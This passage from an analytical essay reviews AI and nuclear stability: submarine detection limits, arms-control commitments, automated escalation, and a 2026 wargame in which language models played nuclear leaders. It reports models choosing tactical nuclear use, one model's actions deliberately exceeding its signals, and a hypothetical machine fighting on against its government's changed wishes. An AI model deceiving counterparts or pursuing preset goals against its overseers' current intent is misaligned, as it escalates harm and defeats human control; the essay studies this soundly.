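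Robots with these ranges might still be useful in a narrow passage. The Miyako Strait, the main route from the East China Sea into the Philippine Sea, is about 250 km wide. If each robot can detect a submarine within a kilometre on either side, a single line of 125 could span it, ignoring depth and breakdowns. With a range of six kilometres, 21 would be enough. Payne's idea might therefore work as a tripwire. But a Chinese study that Stefanick cites estimates that American and Japanese microphones on the seabed there can already detect a slow submarine 5 to 63 km away, depending on the method and conditions, so the robots would be a modest addition to an existing system.

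Watching the open ocean would take far more robots. American missile submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of it, and covering just ten million at once would take more than three million robots, each with a detection range of one kilometre. Russian and Chinese submarines tend to stay in "bastions", waters near home that their own ships, aircraft and sensors protect, so they may never cross the robots' line.

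False alarms make the problem worse. A search of a large, noisy area involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a signal is a submarine. A system that made a million such decisions an hour, mistaking empty water for a submarine once in a thousand times, would report about a thousand submarines an hour that were not there. A less sensitive system would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real submarines. Better algorithms can improve this trade-off but cannot remove it, and an enemy can make it worse with decoys. Russia has advertised an underwater drone, the Surrogat, that imitates a submarine and has a range of over 1,400 km.

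Stefanick mainly argues that the same technology helps the side that is hiding. An American attack submarine might be looking for a Russian missile submarine while the Russians use seabed sensors to look for the American one. If both searches are random, the chance that the Russians succeed first is their rate of detection divided by the sum of the two rates. If their rate is three times the American rate, they will succeed first 75% of the time. They can improve those odds by laying more sensors, which is much easier close to home than in an enemy's waters. Stefanick expects submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least the next 20 years.

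Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reaches a similar conclusion after reviewing quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, offers a real, though gradual, improvement. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that sensors will be good enough even against British and Chinese submarines that must use known passages.

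Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, disagrees, arguing that AI is making the ocean transparent and that submarines will no longer move unseen. DW reports that a Chinese team is aiming for a detection network that learns from submarines' attempts to evade it. But that network is still an aim, and the physics of weak signals makes Stefanick and Sanchez more persuasive about the large fleets. Payne also worried about states with small nuclear arsenals, which can lose fewer weapons before they are unable to retaliate. A study of the American, Russian and Chinese fleets doesn't show that those states' weapons are safe. A government might also act rashly if it wrongly believed that its submarines could be detected.

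### Arms control so far

Payne predicted that norms would follow the technology, and that law would come later still. Two of the best-known measures since then are political commitments rather than treaties. The US State Department issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023, and sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

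The second commitment came earlier than Payne's sequence suggests. Evidence about how armed forces will put recent AI into nuclear systems is still scarce, so on this narrow question the norm seems to have come before the technology. The promise was probably easy to make, since few leaders want to give up control of their nuclear weapons. It also avoids the problem of defining AI, because it sets requirements for people rather than for the technology.

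In 2026 Horowitz proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, through which countries could share information about the military machine-learning systems they deploy. This would reduce misunderstandings without requiring anyone to count algorithms. Limits on autonomous weapons would be much harder to check. Horowitz explained why in 2018 using the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that a pilot flies remotely. A version that flew and fired by itself would look identical from the outside, because only the software would differ.

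## Speed, escalation and machine judgement in a crisis

Payne argues that machines can escalate a war that neither government wants to enlarge. Suppose two navies face each other in a strait. One lets software decide when to fire, while the other waits two minutes for an officer's decision. The second navy may lose its ships before the officer decides, so it automates too. Each side's software then reacts to the other's before anyone on either bridge knows what started the exchange. Payne compares this to automatic trading programs, which have caused drastic swings in financial markets. He expects armed forces to have trouble keeping a person "in the loop", approving each action, or even "on the loop", watching and able to intervene, because both take time that a rival may not allow.

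AI also lacks an obvious stopping place like the one the nuclear taboo provides. The same AI methods can run supply convoys, find targets and help to manage a nuclear exchange, so no use stands out as the first. Payne thinks a state with AI could achieve escalation dominance over an opponent with only conventional forces at any level of fighting, but he calls the position between two states with AI unclear. The nuclear threshold would still exist in a war that AI had intensified, and leaders could refuse to cross it if the decision was still theirs.

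The third danger is that a machine may keep pursuing the goals people gave it beforehand after the fighting has changed what they want. Payne gives three options for what it should follow: what people wanted at the outset, what they want now, or what the machine calculates will best suit the future they might want. Suppose a government orders a machine to hold an island, and after two days of heavy losses the public wants a ceasefire. Under the first option the machine would fight on, and under the second it would stop. Under the third, it might fight for one more day to get terms that it calculated people would be glad of later.

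Payne sees danger in a gap between instruction and intention, or between how a machine solves a problem and how the people directing it would solve it if they were as fast and clever. He does not say that machines are aggressive by nature. He imagines an AI that escalates to meet criteria of reputation and credibility that somebody set in advance, and that cannot reflect on the consequences in time to change course. Language models ease part of this problem because they can accept a new order at any moment, but that helps little if events move faster than anyone can write one. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) likewise see a danger without malice, warning that current AI could speed up escalation, amplify human blind spots and swamp leaders with information during a crisis.

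### Would governments take the risk?

Fear of a fast opponent may be dangerous in itself. Edward Geist, a nuclear-security specialist at the research organisation RAND, told the World Economic Forum (2018) that AI might make people think they will lose "if they hesitate". Horowitz describes how leaders who expect to lose a conventional war in hours might adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons as soon as sensors indicate an attack, or give subordinates advance permission to fire them.

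But Horowitz does not think this has to happen. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Software that spots a launch two minutes sooner can even give a president two more minutes to think. His main reply is that a government's willingness to automate depends on its second-strike capability. If it is sure that it can retaliate after an attack, it does not need to decide in minutes and has little reason to let a machine decide. It has more reason if it expects to lose its weapons in the first strike. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be tempted to automate, and that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers may fit the pattern. He presents this as a prediction.

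Horowitz's reply is more reassuring about the United States, which has good reason to trust its submarines, than about a crisis between a secure state and an insecure one, because the insecure state may determine how fast both sides act. Payne's fear also begins with conventional weapons, where speed brings a clear advantage and a mistake seems tolerable. Horowitz accepts that a conventional war could endanger a country's nuclear forces if they share command systems with its conventional forces.

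James Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* (2023) is more pessimistic. As Payne summarises it in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Johnson argues that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling on which nuclear stability depends. A state might then escalate inadvertently, by taking a step it considers limited but its opponent sees as the start of something larger. A government confident in its second strike is less likely to panic, but it could still misread such a step.

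A Soviet false alarm in 1983 shows how much can depend on one person's doubts. The early-warning system reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust a more impressive machine. Engineers would also have to train such a machine largely on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones.

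Besides gaining speed, governments might automate to make their nuclear threats more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could do this. Their earlier experiments, as Payne describes them, suggest that automated threats may be more credible because humans have less control over them. A leader who wants an enemy to believe that retaliation is certain may therefore give up some of the control that Horowitz expects leaders to protect.

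### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

Payne's 2026 paper tested how language models behave when they play the leaders. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China crisis. By Payne's account, they found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

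In 2025 Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros also tested models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Across nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even where doing so ruined them, and Anthropic's Claude adapted.

The nuclear experiment used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

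On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, signalled what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at once, and each saw the other's signal and actual move only on the next turn. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Models read a description of each option but did not see its score, which ranged from −95 to 1,000. A nuclear-level move carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that escalated it by one to three steps, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

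Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest choice any model made was a return to pre-crisis positions, about 7% of the time. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those at or above the level of tactical use. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account for his university, gives the 25% figure for tactical use alone.

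Deadlines made a large difference to who won. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were as follows.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of its games with deadlines. The number of games is small, but the same reversal appears against Claude alone. GPT-5.2 lost three open-ended games to Claude and won three against it under deadlines.

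The models were capable of deception. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, which built trust. In the middle of the escalation ladder, where nuclear threats begin, its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time. Its rivals could see this pattern in the record of past moves but did not adjust.

In one game, GPT-5.2 had been restrained for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 then chose several tactical nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident turned them into an attack on the capital and other cities. An accident also caused GPT-5.2's other all-out war, after it had chosen a final warning. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

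### Did the game reward escalation?

Geist, who had warned in 2018 about people who are afraid to hesitate, objected that the simulator's design seemed to strongly encourage escalation. The published rules give his objection considerable support. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores. If one side launched a major conventional assault, worth 80, and the other used a tactical nuclear weapon, worth 450, the gap was 370. If the first side had instead offered a small concession, worth −5, the gap would have been 455 and it would have lost more territory. A threat to destroy cities also counted for much less until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, so a model could make its threats more valuable by crossing the nuclear threshold.

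Some of the instructions also encouraged nuclear use. In one scenario, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The text of another acknowledged the nuclear taboo but stated that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story, because the games with deadlines had different stories from the open-ended games.

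The scoring system alone can't easily explain the escalation, though, because models playing under it behaved very differently. When GPT-5.2 played itself in an open-ended game, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

The headline figures should be read with care. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the totals for each model's behaviour because they include accidents. The paper's table attributes all-out war to GPT-5.2 in 14% of its games, although according to the text the model never chose it. The 95% for tactical use may also be too high, because it counts every option from 450 upwards, including two that only threaten a strike. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*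 (2026) uses the same percentage for signalling, which is milder. According to the paper, both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games.

Other simulations have escalated less. Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, says the King's experiment offers limited insight into real escalation. Keay ran hundreds of simulations of more concrete crises, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and gave the model military doctrine and historical cases. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and most crises ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. But Keay also required the model to explicitly weigh escalation against restraint, so the design of his simulations may have shaped their results too.

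In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (War on the Rocks, 2026), League and Dawson expected to reproduce the escalation that Rivera's team and Payne had found. Their two nuclear-armed states avoided war in the first game and again in the second, after one had received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players set their own agendas in these two games, but for a third, League and Dawson gave one side the explicit aim of settling the dispute on its own terms. They think nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from.

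Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. As he expected, newer models have since replaced the three he tested, and they may behave differently. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit, and that open-ended wargames should today be used to stress-test the models themselves. Payne's experiment is more convincing as such a test than as a forecast of what a government would do with AI advice.

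### A mind free of human bias?

In 2018, Payne expected AI to avoid excessive optimism, poor judgement of risk and loss aversion. The models of 2026 often looked more human. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how aggressive its rivals would be. It also attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had signalled to poor self-control, although Claude's own explanations suggest that the habit was deliberate. Models treated rivals' accidents as intentional, and none told an opponent that its own escalation had been a mistake. Unlike GPT-5.2, Gemini tended to overestimate its rivals' aggression, while Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out.

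The models' gambles under deadlines look like loss aversion but may have been sensible play. In one scenario, whoever held more territory after turn 15 won everything. A model that was behind on the last turn would have no chance of winning through restraint, so a nuclear strike with a 20% chance of success would improve its odds. A machine without loss aversion would also take that gamble, as long as the destruction did not count against it. To detect loss aversion, an experimenter would have to offer the same odds and outcomes twice, once described as gains and once as losses. Payne had already studied how language models handle risk, and reported in the title of his 2025 paper that "prospect theory", the psychological theory that includes loss aversion, "emerges" in them. That finding counts against the unbiased machine he described in 2018.

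The nuclear taboo is harder to judge. The models treated the first use of a nuclear weapon as a distinct step, but they took that step readily and hesitated mainly before all-out war. Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. They may also have learned from Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Or the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, since no crisis has yet been severe enough to break it. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, partly because Payne did not run the same game with people, who would in any case have known that nobody was going to die.

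The experiment more clearly supports Payne's older worry about instructions. GPT-5.2 seemed restrained until a scenario made defeat final, and then it used nuclear weapons. A government that tested such a model only in open-ended crises could badly misjudge how the model would act on an order with a deadline.

### Maven in the Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is a real example of AI-assisted speed, though in choosing targets rather than in deciding whether to escalate. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. This average does not show how long anyone spent checking each target, because many teams can work at once.

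One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials cited in press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. There could still have been over-reliance on AI if a human made the final decision, since a person can approve a target without checking it properly. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.
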